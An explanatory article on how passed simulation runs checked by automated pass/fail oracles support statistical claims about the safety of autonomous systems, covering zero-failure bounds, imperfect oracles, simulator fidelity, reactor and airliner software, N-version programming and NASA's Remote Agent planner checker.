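# Simulation testing with automated pass/fail checks as evidence that autonomous systems will behave well

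## How passed simulation runs become a statistical claim

Simulation testing runs software inside a computer model of the machine it will control and that machine's surroundings. Engineers rely on it for autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each step. These include spacecraft out of radio contact, driverless cars, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. People often can't step in fast enough when such a system goes wrong, so its developers want evidence beforehand that it will behave well. A simulator can run thousands or millions of trials cheaply and safely. No team of people could watch them all, so a program usually checks the results.

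Simulation results are usually reported as a count, such as "all 30,000 runs passed". A buyer or regulator wants to know how often the system will fail in use. A short formula relates the count to that failure rate, but many real test campaigns do not meet its conditions.

### The four parts of a campaign

A simulation campaign is a planned set of simulated runs of one version of the software. It has four parts: the software under test, the simulator, a rule for drawing the situations the software will face, and the oracle, which is the program or rule that decides whether a run passed or failed.

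Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test campaign for software in a nuclear reactor's primary protection system, which has to shut the reactor down when sensor readings call for it and keep it safe afterwards. The utility company owned a simulator that could generate those readings. The testers first picked a type of event, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then its details, such as the size and place of the break. Both choices followed set probabilities, which together made up the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in real use. The parties accepted that they had a correct oracle, meaning that they could tell for each demand on the system whether it had responded as it should. The target was 5,000 demands without a failure,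 to support the claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

The utility and the regulator settled much of this by agreeing, before the statistical analysis began, that the simulated demands were representative and that the verdicts would be right. Such agreements may be reasonable for a reactor, because engineers have catalogued reactor emergencies for decades. They are harder to reach for a machine that lands on another planet or drives through a city, and more runs cannot make up for a wrong assumption.

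### Deciding whether a run passed

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that draws on 694 publications, traces the term "test oracle" to the computer scientist William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. It is worst for programs that, in the words of the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, were "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, the engineers of a rover's route planner can recognise a terrible route, but they have no list of the right ones.

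Testers therefore use whatever sources they can as oracles, the references for deciding whether a test passed. Howden's 1981 description of oracles, which the testing consultancy DevelopSense reprints, already included tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design documents.

The most direct source for an oracle is a written specification. For a program that squares its input, the oracle checks that the output equals the input times itself. For a drone, it might check that the aircraft reached its target and never came within two metres of an obstacle. But a specification is always a simplification, and the oracle doesn't check anything its writers left out, so a drone that met both conditions but drained its battery completely would still pass.

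When there is no usable specification, a second program can take its place. Another team writes its own version of the software, perhaps in another programming language, and the oracle compares the two outputs. Weyuker and Davis called this a pseudo-oracle. Testers do much the same when they compare a new release with the previous one, assuming the old release was right.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation that must hold between two runs of the same program, so it needs neither a specification of the answer nor a second program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the exponential function. A tester may not know the correct output for 0.3, but the output for 0.3 multiplied by the output for −0.3 must equal 1 if the program is correct. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) applied the idea to simulated drones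 that flew between two points 100 metres apart. One relation compared a flight from A to B past an obstacle with the flight back, and required at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction. For another, two drones flew separate, unobstructed paths and then flew them in reverse. This relation required that the distances and durations roughly match and that neither drone make any avoidance manoeuvre.

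Both relations show that an oracle can pass faulty behaviour. The obstacle relation counts manoeuvres, so on its own it would pass a drone that swerved once and then hit the obstacle. The relation for two drones originally tolerated a difference of 3 seconds in flight time. In one test a drone was slow to register that it had reached a waypoint, the durations differed by about 7 seconds, and the check failed. Adigun and colleagues attributed the delay to simple overload, widened the tolerance to 10 seconds and saw no further failures. They may well have been right about the cause, but the check would now also pass a 7-second delay caused by a fault in the drone's software.

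The simplest oracles check only for a crash or a missed time limit. Barr and colleagues call a crash check an implicit oracle because it requires no knowledge of what the program is for, although they add that behaviour that is abnormal in one system may be normal in another. A time limit, however, has to be specified. Binns, in *A Statistical Approach to V&V for Embedded Systems*, tested the controller of a small ducted-fan aircraft that a soldier can carry. The controller repeats a calculation until the result settles, and it has to settle quickly or the aircraft misses its control deadlines. Binns labelled a run positive if two repetitions were enough and negative otherwise. This label is unambiguous and easy to compute, but it covers only how quickly the calculation settles, so a run that settled promptly on a bad value would still be labelled positive.

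Barr and colleagues define an oracle as sound if everything it accepts is correct, and as complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms, which waste engineers' time but at least get noticed. An unsound oracle produces false passes, which are failed runs that it accepts. Nobody investigates a passed run, so false passes tend to stay in the count that goes into the formula.

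### From passed runs to a bound

Suppose for now that the oracle is perfect, that the simulator is faithful, and that each run is an independent draw from the operational profile. Let p be the unknown probability that the software fails in a run. The chance that one run passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs all pass is

(1 − p)^n.

If the failure probability p were large, n passes in a row would be unlikely. Testers choose a threshold a, say 5%, and exclude every value of p for which the probability of that result, (1 − p)^n, is below a. The largest remaining value, 1 − a^(1/n), is the zero-failure bound, an upper limit on p at confidence 1 − a. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) proves the bound in this form for agents whose episodes are drawn independently from the operating distribution.

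For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the condition becomes roughly n × p > −ln(a). For a = 5%, −ln(a) is 2.996, so the bound on p is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

If the probability of failure per run, p, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 passes in a row is 0.9999^30,000, or 4.98%, just under the 5% limit. The exact minimum is 29,956 runs. Claiming a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many again, because the 3 in 3/p becomes 4.6. The reactor test used 99% confidence and a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright give the exact minimum for this as 4,603 demands, slightly fewer than the 5,000 planned.

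Testing can still support a statistical claim after one failure, but it takes more demands. Littlewood and Wright calculate that 6,636 demands with one failure would support the same claim as 4,603 with none. Even when the statistics support the claim, regulators of safety-critical systems will not license software with a known fault, however rarely that fault causes a failure.

The assumption that test runs are independent deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the usual justification, that demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them, and then offers a method for correlated outcomes. Binns thinks independence rarely holds in practice, since execution times, for instance, depend on what the hardware was doing just before.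 In a simulator, testers can make runs independent by restarting everything before each one. But if the real system operates for months without a restart, those runs don't represent how it is used, and they won't reveal a fault that builds up over weeks.

The claim also has to be fixed before the runs, because choosing it afterwards weakens what the same runs can show. Binns looked for the largest range of speeds and turning rates within which the controller met its limit, and so used the data to choose the region. The error bound then had to hold for every region that could have been chosen. With 34,000 samples and a fairly simple family of regions, Binns could state the share of bad points to within 5 percentage points, at about 96% confidence. With a more flexible family, the same samples gave no confidence at all, and about 82,000 were needed. Had the region been fixed in advance, 34,000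 passed runs drawn from inside it would have excluded any failure rate above about 1 in 11,000.

### What 95% confidence means

"Less than 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence" means that software with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This is a property of the test procedure, so it does not establish a 95% probability that the system is this safe.

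Suppose a supplier's methods only ever produce software that fails 2 times in 10,000 runs. About one version in 400 will complete 30,000 runs without a failure by luck, so if the supplier keeps submitting versions, some will eventually pass. Every version that passes will have twice the failure rate the bound allows. The procedure stays within its 5% error limit, since it passes far fewer than 5% of the bad versions, yet the probability that a passed version meets the bound is zero. Littlewood and Wright make the related point that a system put through the same test repeatedly will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate.

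To calculate a probability about the software itself, assessors must state what they believed before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) sets out this Bayesian approach. It treats the failure rate as uncertain, starts from a prior distribution over its possible values, and updates that distribution on the test results. The result is a literal probability, such as 0.95, that the failure rate is below some limit. However, the approach requires a complete prior, which few assessors can honestly supply. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) also combines test results with prior assumptions about the software and information about its inputs.

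Littlewood and Wright use the simplest prior, under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This gives 4,602 demands, compared with 4,603 from the classical calculation. The two readings can therefore give almost the same number, but only for someone who starts from that prior, which nobody who knew the supplier above would do.

They also object to bounds of either sort because being 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly as high as 1, and the bound doesn't show how much higher. A reactor operator cares about whether the system will get through its next demands. With the same flat prior, the 4,602 passed demands that give this 99% confidence also give about an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands, which is much less reassuring.

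### Runs that find faults and runs that estimate a rate

Engineers run simulations to find faults or to estimate a failure rate, and reports do not always distinguish the two. A tester trying to find faults chooses difficult situations, such as sensors failing together, extreme winds, or two events coinciding at the worst possible moment. Estimating a rate requires sampling situations in proportion to how often they occur in operation, so most of them are routine.

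Only runs drawn to estimate a rate support the 3/n bound. In the derivation, p is the failure probability under the distribution from which the runs come. If an engineer picks 30,000 situations by hand, p is the failure probability under that engineer's habits of picking. Passing hand-picked situations should sometimes count for more because they are harder than ordinary ones, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much more, and "harder" is difficult to define for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, contrast software with a mechanical part, which gives good evidence that it can survive a light load by surviving a heavy one. Software fails on particular combinations of events, with no clear scale of stress from easy to hard. They therefore regard stress testing of software as a debugging aid much more than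 a way to evaluate dependability. Similarly, according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), tests that use extreme heat and vibration to provoke failures in electronics are not intended for reliability assessment.

A tester can still favour dangerous situations and recover a rate through importance sampling, provided the tester knows exactly how much they are oversampled. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives guarantees for this method from finite samples. The runs can also be done in any order. In the reactor campaign, the testers found it convenient to run the demands in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. Littlewood and Wright note that the testers then had to complete the whole sample before drawing a conclusion, because a batch is not a random sample of the whole.

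A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini remark that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody can test a program in one environment and calculate from the results how reliable it will be in another.

### When the oracle misses failures

Now drop the assumption of a perfect oracle. Suppose it misses a share m of all failures, and that the misses are independent of the kind of failure. A run then ends in a recorded failure with probability p(1 − m), and the argument goes through as before with that quantity in place of p. At 95% confidence the bound becomes about

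3 / (n(1 − m)).

After 30,000 passes, a perfect oracle supports an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The bound rises to 2 in 10,000 if the oracle misses half of all failures, and to 1 in 1,000 if it misses nine in ten. This weakening is limited, and more runs can reverse it.

This argument depends heavily on the words "independent of the kind", which are seldom true, because oracles overlook the failures their authors did not think of. An oracle that checks distance to obstacles but not battery charge catches nearly all collisions and no flat batteries. The failure probability then splits into a part the oracle can detect and a part it cannot. The runs bound the detectable part at 3/n, but they place no bound on the undetectable part, since a run with an undetectable failure would still pass.

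A second program used as the oracle has a subtler version of this weakness. It cannot detect a failure when both programs give the same wrong answer. This is a shared error, a mistake present both in the system and in the simulator or oracle that tests it. Using separate teams makes such errors less common but does not eliminate them. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which independently written versions failed together more often than chance would predict. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so if one team got an input wrong, the other is more likely to have done so too. The comparison is therefore weakest on the hard inputs, where the software most needs checking.

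In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) found that the usual calculation gives too much confidence when the oracle can miss failures. They concluded that testers may still reach very low bounds on the failure probability, but cannot raise their confidence in those bounds as high as they like without very strong assumptions about the detection mechanism, which they consider unlikely to hold in practice. For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the oracle cannot detect the way this software fails. A million passes do not reduce that 2%, because such an oracle would have passed the million runs too. Any further confidence has to come from examining the oracle, for instance by planting known failures and counting how many it flags. This measures the oracle's miss rate only for failures that somebody thought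 to plant.

### Rare situations and unmodelled ones

The remaining assumption is that the software runs under the same conditions in the simulator as it will in operation. Fidelity is how closely the simulator's behaviour matches that of the real system and its surroundings. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) splits the mismatch into two error terms, one for the difference between the simulated and real systems and one for the difference between the simulated and real environments. It acknowledges that the first is hard to calculate or control because so little is known about the real system.

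Where real data exist, testers can check the simulator against them before trusting its counts. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an invented example that uses near-misses, because failures are usually too rare to compare. The simulator first produces 45 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios and fails the comparison with reality. After improvements, it produces 58 in 2,000 and passes. The testers then run 50,000 scenarios, count 1,415 near-misses, and estimate the rate at 2.83%, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. That standard error measures only how precisely they know the simulator's near-miss rate. Drawing conclusions about failures on the road also depends on the earlier comparison, which used far fewer scenarios, and on near-misses being a fair guide to failures.

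Simulating situations at the wrong frequencies is a milder problem than leaving them out. If no situation is more than k times as common in operation as in the campaign, the true failure rate is at most k times the simulated one, and the bound becomes 3k/n. A rare situation, which the simulator can produce but seldom draws, can make k large, but k stays finite. If operation includes an unmodelled situation, which the simulator cannot produce, k is infinite and the runs no longer bound the failure rate.

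Statistics can account for rare situations. Suppose one occurs in 1 run in 100,000 and always causes a failure. A campaign of 30,000 runs will probably miss the fault, since it has only about a 26% chance of including the situation even once. The campaign's bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure probability still holds, because the fault adds only 1 in 100,000. A million runs would include the situation about ten times on average.

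More runs do nothing for an unmodelled situation. Let q be the share of real operation that lies outside the simulator, let p_inside be the failure probability in situations the simulator can produce, and let p_outside be the failure probability in the rest. The total is

(1 − q) × p_inside + q × p_outside.

Testing bounds p_inside but not p_outside, which could be as high as 1, so nobody can bound the total much below q without other evidence.

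Suppose a million runs have all passed, and 1 real operation in 1,000 involves something the simulator lacks. The runs bound p_inside at 3 in a million. If the software always fails in the unmodelled situations, the bound on the total failure rate is about 1.003 in 1,000, so reporting 3 in a million would understate it by a factor of more than 300. With only 3,000 passed runs, the bound would be about 2 in 1,000. The other 997,000 runs cut it roughly in half, and no number of further runs could bring it below 1 in 1,000.

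Setting p_outside = 1 is probably too pessimistic. Software often copes with situations its designers never considered, and a run-time monitor, which watches the system in operation and intervenes when it approaches its limits, may catch some of the rest. But a lower value has to be justified. To bring the total down to 1 in 100,000 in this example, the developers would have to show that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 140 unmodelled situations. Simulation cannot show this because unmodelled situations are, by definition, absent from it. The evidence would have to come from real operation, physical margins, or a monitor that does not depend on knowing what went wrong.

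Worse, q is itself unknown. The zero-failure bound applies to it too: if engineers examine fairly drawn records of 100 real operations and find that the simulator could have produced every one, then q is below about 3% at 95% confidence. This might be useful for a car fleet with millions of recorded trips, but the first spacecraft of its type has no records to examine. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, defends writing such arguments out formally because doing so can expose an outlandish claim and identify the evidence that a more modest claim would need. Here the formula shows that, past a certain point, spending a few hundred hours looking for what the simulator leaves out is more useful than running another million simulations.

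### When the software changes

This reasoning applies to only one version of the software. After a change, the new version has its own p, and the count of passed runs restarts at zero unless there is a further argument for treating the old version's runs as evidence about the new one.

Littlewood and Wright show that restarting a test from zero after a failure and repair can be too lenient. In the reactor example, the repaired system would again have to pass 4,602 demands (the figure under the flat prior). But an early failure is evidence against the software as a whole and the people who wrote it, and restarting ignores that evidence. By Littlewood and Wright's calculation, the repaired system needs 6,634 further passes if the failure came on the first demand and 5,635 if it came on the 1,000th. If it came on the 4,602nd, the system needs only 2,033 more, because the long run of earlier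 successes still counts. When they state the goal as a probability of completing a given number of future demands without failure, which they prefer for safety-critical systems, the repaired system faces a longer test than the original no matter when the failure came.

Even these rules assume that the repair did not make the software worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and reduce reliability by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Developers who want to avoid that long run must argue that the new version is no worse than the old one, for example by proving that the altered code cannot affect the behaviour under test. This argument may be sound for a corrected label on a display, but it is much harder to make for a retrained neural network,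 because one update can alter the network's response to every input.

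## Airliner software, reactor protection and the failure rates that testing can reach

Aviation and nuclear regulators both approve software whose failure could kill people, but they use very different targets. For civil airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. For software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, the British targets lie between 1 failure in 1,000 demands and 1 in 10,000. Testers can show in weeks or months that software meets the reactor targets, but they cannot do this for the airliner target by running the real system. Engineers have argued for more than thirty years about what should replace such a test.

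### One failure in a billion hours

The airliner target is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. But by the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of the system.

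Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that met this target would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. Distinguishing such a system from one ten times worse, with small chances of error either way, would require testing until the third failure. This would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies, and Butler and Finelli note that test budgets rarely allow more than ten.

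Aviation authorities dealt with this by excluding software faults from the one-in-a-billion figure. The industry's software guidelines, DO-178, set no failure rate because the committee that wrote them found no estimation method it could trust to the level required. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording from a later edition. Developers follow recommended practices and document that they have done so. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying the system on evidence that cannot show it. Some officials conceded the point. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

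### Extrapolating from the faults already fixed

Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the failure rate falls during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this decline, and engineers can extrapolate the curve to failure rates too low to observe.

Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10^15 per input to meet their target. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach that level once testers had removed 23 faults, but the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to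 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, so those that remain rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

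### Versions that fail together

N-version programming was meant to get very high reliability from several ordinary programs. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. Testers can establish that rate in about five weeks at one input per second. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion, which at the same speed is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. If independence isn't assumed, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure within an hour anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

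*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a separate "gold" program, which had already been through several million test cases.

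The versions were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) uses the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more versions should fail on the same input if they fail independently. Subtracting the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does from 1 gives about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

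The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when numerical precision is limited. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of 180 degrees but forgot an angle of zero, or the reverse. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault affected versions from both universities. They cautioned that the result came from versions of one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience, and they did not conclude that N-version programming fails to help. Littlewood and Strigini read the experiments of that period as showing a real gain in reliability, though much less than independent failures would give.

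Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 versions from the same specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, the blog post's calculation gives 6 expected joint failures for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The observed numbers were 426, 424 and 424. Such similar counts in three languages could come from one misunderstanding that many agents share or from a reference program that is itself wrong on those inputs, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

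Better programmers might produce versions that do fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody could establish this at the level airliners need. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. An experiment can refute independence if joint failures are common enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did. Confirming independence for an airliner requires measuring the joint failure rate, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

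### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking how confident a person should be after a long run without failures. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, written λ. The chance of no failure in t₀ hours is then e^(−λt₀). For an observer who starts with no preference among the possible rates, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

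t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, about a 10% chance of running another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. It would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is artificially ignorant, since most engineers have some reason to trust the methods they used. So they also asked what someone would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples the observer must already have put that chance at 46%, and in another at 49.9%. The test adds little, and almost all of the confidence comes from whatever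 justified the earlier belief.

A good record with similar products adds less evidence than one might hope. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer who initially knew nothing about its success rate should expect the next system to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is about 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

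### The protection software at Sizewell B

Reactor protection avoids most of these difficulties. The software normally restarts from the same state after each shutdown, so a tester can simulate one emergency after another without waiting years between them. Butler and Finelli allowed for systems that rarely receive inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their ten-hour target takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They saw little use in this for flight control, because its input rate cannot be reduced to shorten the testing.

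The target is also less strict because the software is not the only safeguard. A minister told Parliament that Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system that is not computer-based (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Littlewood and Strigini (2011) give the requirement for the plant's protection as a whole as 1 failure in 10 million demands in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. A primary system that fails once in 1,000 demands and a secondary that fails once in 10,000 would together meet that requirement if they fail independently. Independence is easier to defend here than for two programs, because a system without software cannot share a coding mistake. Both systems could still be affected by the same error in the analysis of possible accidents.

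British guidance in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The zero-failure bound requires 46,050 demands without a failure to show that figure at 99% confidence. If each demand took ten minutes, one test rig would need 320 days and ten rigs would need about a month.

The actual test was smaller. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that the final version of Sizewell B's primary system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence. This matches the campaign that Littlewood and Wright describe without naming the plant. Littlewood and Wright say that the utility volunteered the test and that it played no part in licensing, but Bishop and Povyakalo place it in a programme of independent checks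 that the regulator required. Statistical testing remains part of British practice. EDF Energy (2024) lists it among the confidence-building measures that a plant operator can choose from, alongside static code analysis and records of earlier use.

The test cases have to follow the reactor's operational profile. A plant model turns each event, such as a pump failure or a control rod fault, into changing temperatures, pressures, coolant flows and neutron levels. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that the readings must be ones the plant could have produced and must come in the right proportions. In work published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, American researchers have drawn their cases from the accident sequences in a plant's risk assessment. The proportions then depend on an existing analysis and include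 any mistakes in it.

According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the right response is relatively easy to determine because every simulated emergency should end with the reactor shutting down. An automated check for this would be unlikely to miss a failure to shut down. But a check that tested only for a shutdown would also pass a system that shut the reactor down constantly, so it could not support any claim about unnecessary shutdowns.

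The equipment under test was also only part of the system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates connected to a representative set of the protection equipment. The full system has four divisions and acts when two of them agree, but the testers had only one division available for the statistical tests. Testing one division can reveal faults in its software but not in the voting between divisions.

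The figure of 5,000 demands on the final version doesn't show how many discrepancies engineers found earlier, or how many they traced to the oracle or the test rig. Those numbers would help in judging the result. When engineers decide that the software was right and the oracle wrong, they change the oracle to agree with the software. Some of these changes are bound to be justified, but if one is mistaken, the same failure will pass in every later run.

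### Faster simulation

Simulation could reduce the time needed to test airliner software. A thousand computers, each running the flight software a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion simulated hours in 125 days. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated campaigns feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test harness and the pass/fail check (the oracle) are completely trustworthy.

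How far engineers have to trust their list of situations to simulate depends on the target failure rate. If a situation missing from the list always makes the software fail and occurs once in 100 million flight hours, it alone would put the failure rate at ten times the airliner limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would meet it only about once in 30 years, so engineers would probably not learn of it from flight records in time. At Sizewell B, an omission would exceed the target by the same factor only if it affected about 1 demand in 100. Engineers have a much better chance of thinking of an event that common, although a reactor faces too few real demands for them to check their list against experience.

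*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1993) shows how much test results can depend on the oracle, the check that decides whether a run passes. It describes a NASA-funded plan to test software that would land a fictitious spacecraft on a planet in many simulated descents, with random winds and starting positions and uncertain values for gravity and air density. The oracle compared three separately written implementations of the same specification, so it could miss errors they shared. A run also counted as a success if the software followed the specification, even if the specification was wrong and the spacecraft crashed as a result.

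### Proof in place of testing

A mathematical proof covers every input, including combinations that no tester would think of, so it seems to avoid the problem of counting test hours. Littlewood and Strigini raised two difficulties in 1993: a proof can contain errors, and the formal description it applies to may not match the real software and its surroundings. They expected better techniques to reduce the first difficulty greatly, and computer-checked proofs have done so. The second remains, because a proof does not cover conditions that the description leaves out, such as ice on a sensor.

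Where the description is right, a proof, unlike a test, gives engineers grounds for believing that the software contains no faults of a certain kind. Longer use does not weaken this belief, because a program without faults is as safe in its billionth hour as in its first. Littlewood and Strigini came to favour stating the strength of the belief as a "probability of perfection". An engineer who is 99% sure that a program is perfect still has to cover the remaining 1% with testing or another safeguard, but this is far easier than showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours from test results alone. The weak point is the evidence for the 99%. As late as 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

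### Probabilistic targets for learned systems

Safety is hardest to prove for machines that rely on large neural networks in places such as city streets and homes. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* argues that proving such a machine safe in every scenario takes too much computation and rests on overly pessimistic assumptions, while simulation alone guarantees nothing and can understate the risk. It proposes proving a weaker claim, that the average failure rate, weighted by how often each scenario occurs, is below a chosen limit, which developers would then lower step by step. The machine could still fail in some unusual scenarios and meet the target.

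Some experts reject failure probabilities for software altogether because they think such figures tempt people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini answer that people who disagree about which development practices are best are really disagreeing about how often the approved systems will have accidents, which is a question about probabilities. Their argument is even stronger for learned systems, because developers can expect from the outset that some scenarios will go wrong.

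Developers who set a probabilistic target still need evidence that the system meets it, and evidence from simulation is only as good as the simulator's fidelity. How much fidelity matters again depends on the target failure rate. For robots that handle objects, the 2025 paper cites a target of one failure in 10,000 items. At ten seconds an item, a real robot could complete the 30,000 faultless trials needed for 95% confidence in about 83 hours, without a simulator. For aircraft, the paper cites one failure in a billion flight hours. Developers could approach that target only through simulation, and they would then have to show that the simulator leaves out almost nothing that could bring an aircraft down.

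## The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, its automated plan checker and the deadlock that testing missed

Test runs of planning software are harder to judge than those of a reactor protection system, because a planning problem can have many acceptable answers, while a reactor emergency has one right response. NASA engineers faced this difficulty in the late 1990s with the Remote Agent, a set of programs that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. It was the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. The engineers built a careful automated checker for its plans, and its planner showed no faults in flight. But the Remote Agent stopped working within a day because of a timing error in the program that carried out the plans.

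### Planner, executive and diagnosis

Flight controllers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands that they have checked in advance. The Remote Agent accepted goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids over the next week and running the engine 90% of the time. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three programs that turned such goals into actions.

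The planner searched for a schedule of activities that met the goals and satisfied every constraint in its model of the spacecraft. For example, the camera had to point at an asteroid while photographing it. When the search reached a dead end, the planner backed up and tried another choice. The executive then broke each activity into commands, sent them to the ordinary flight software and ran many tasks at once. The diagnosis program, called Livingstone, compared those commands with sensor readings, worked out which component had probably failed and suggested a repair. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan.

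Nobody on the ground could review a plan before the executive started carrying it out, so most of the confidence in the plans had to come from testing beforehand. A single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection would switch the Remote Agent off, but this was a cruder safeguard than a monitor that checks individual actions, such as the one that later flew on the EO-1 satellite.

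### Turning a rule into a database query

Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, distinguish two ways the planner could fail. It could run out of time without producing a plan, or it could produce a plan that broke a requirement. They wrote a test oracle for each kind of failure.

The time limit was easy to check, since a run passed if the planner produced a plan in time. Testers could not expect the planner to pass every test, because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially and some solvable problems will always take too long. Smith and colleagues wanted it to succeed on all of the most likely problems and a high proportion of the rest.

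Checking that a plan was correct took more work. In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith describe a program that rewrote the planner's constraints as database queries, loaded each finished plan into a database and ran the queries on it. This is much easier than planning, because the checker only has to examine one schedule, while the planner has to search through possible ones. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and the engineers checked thousands.

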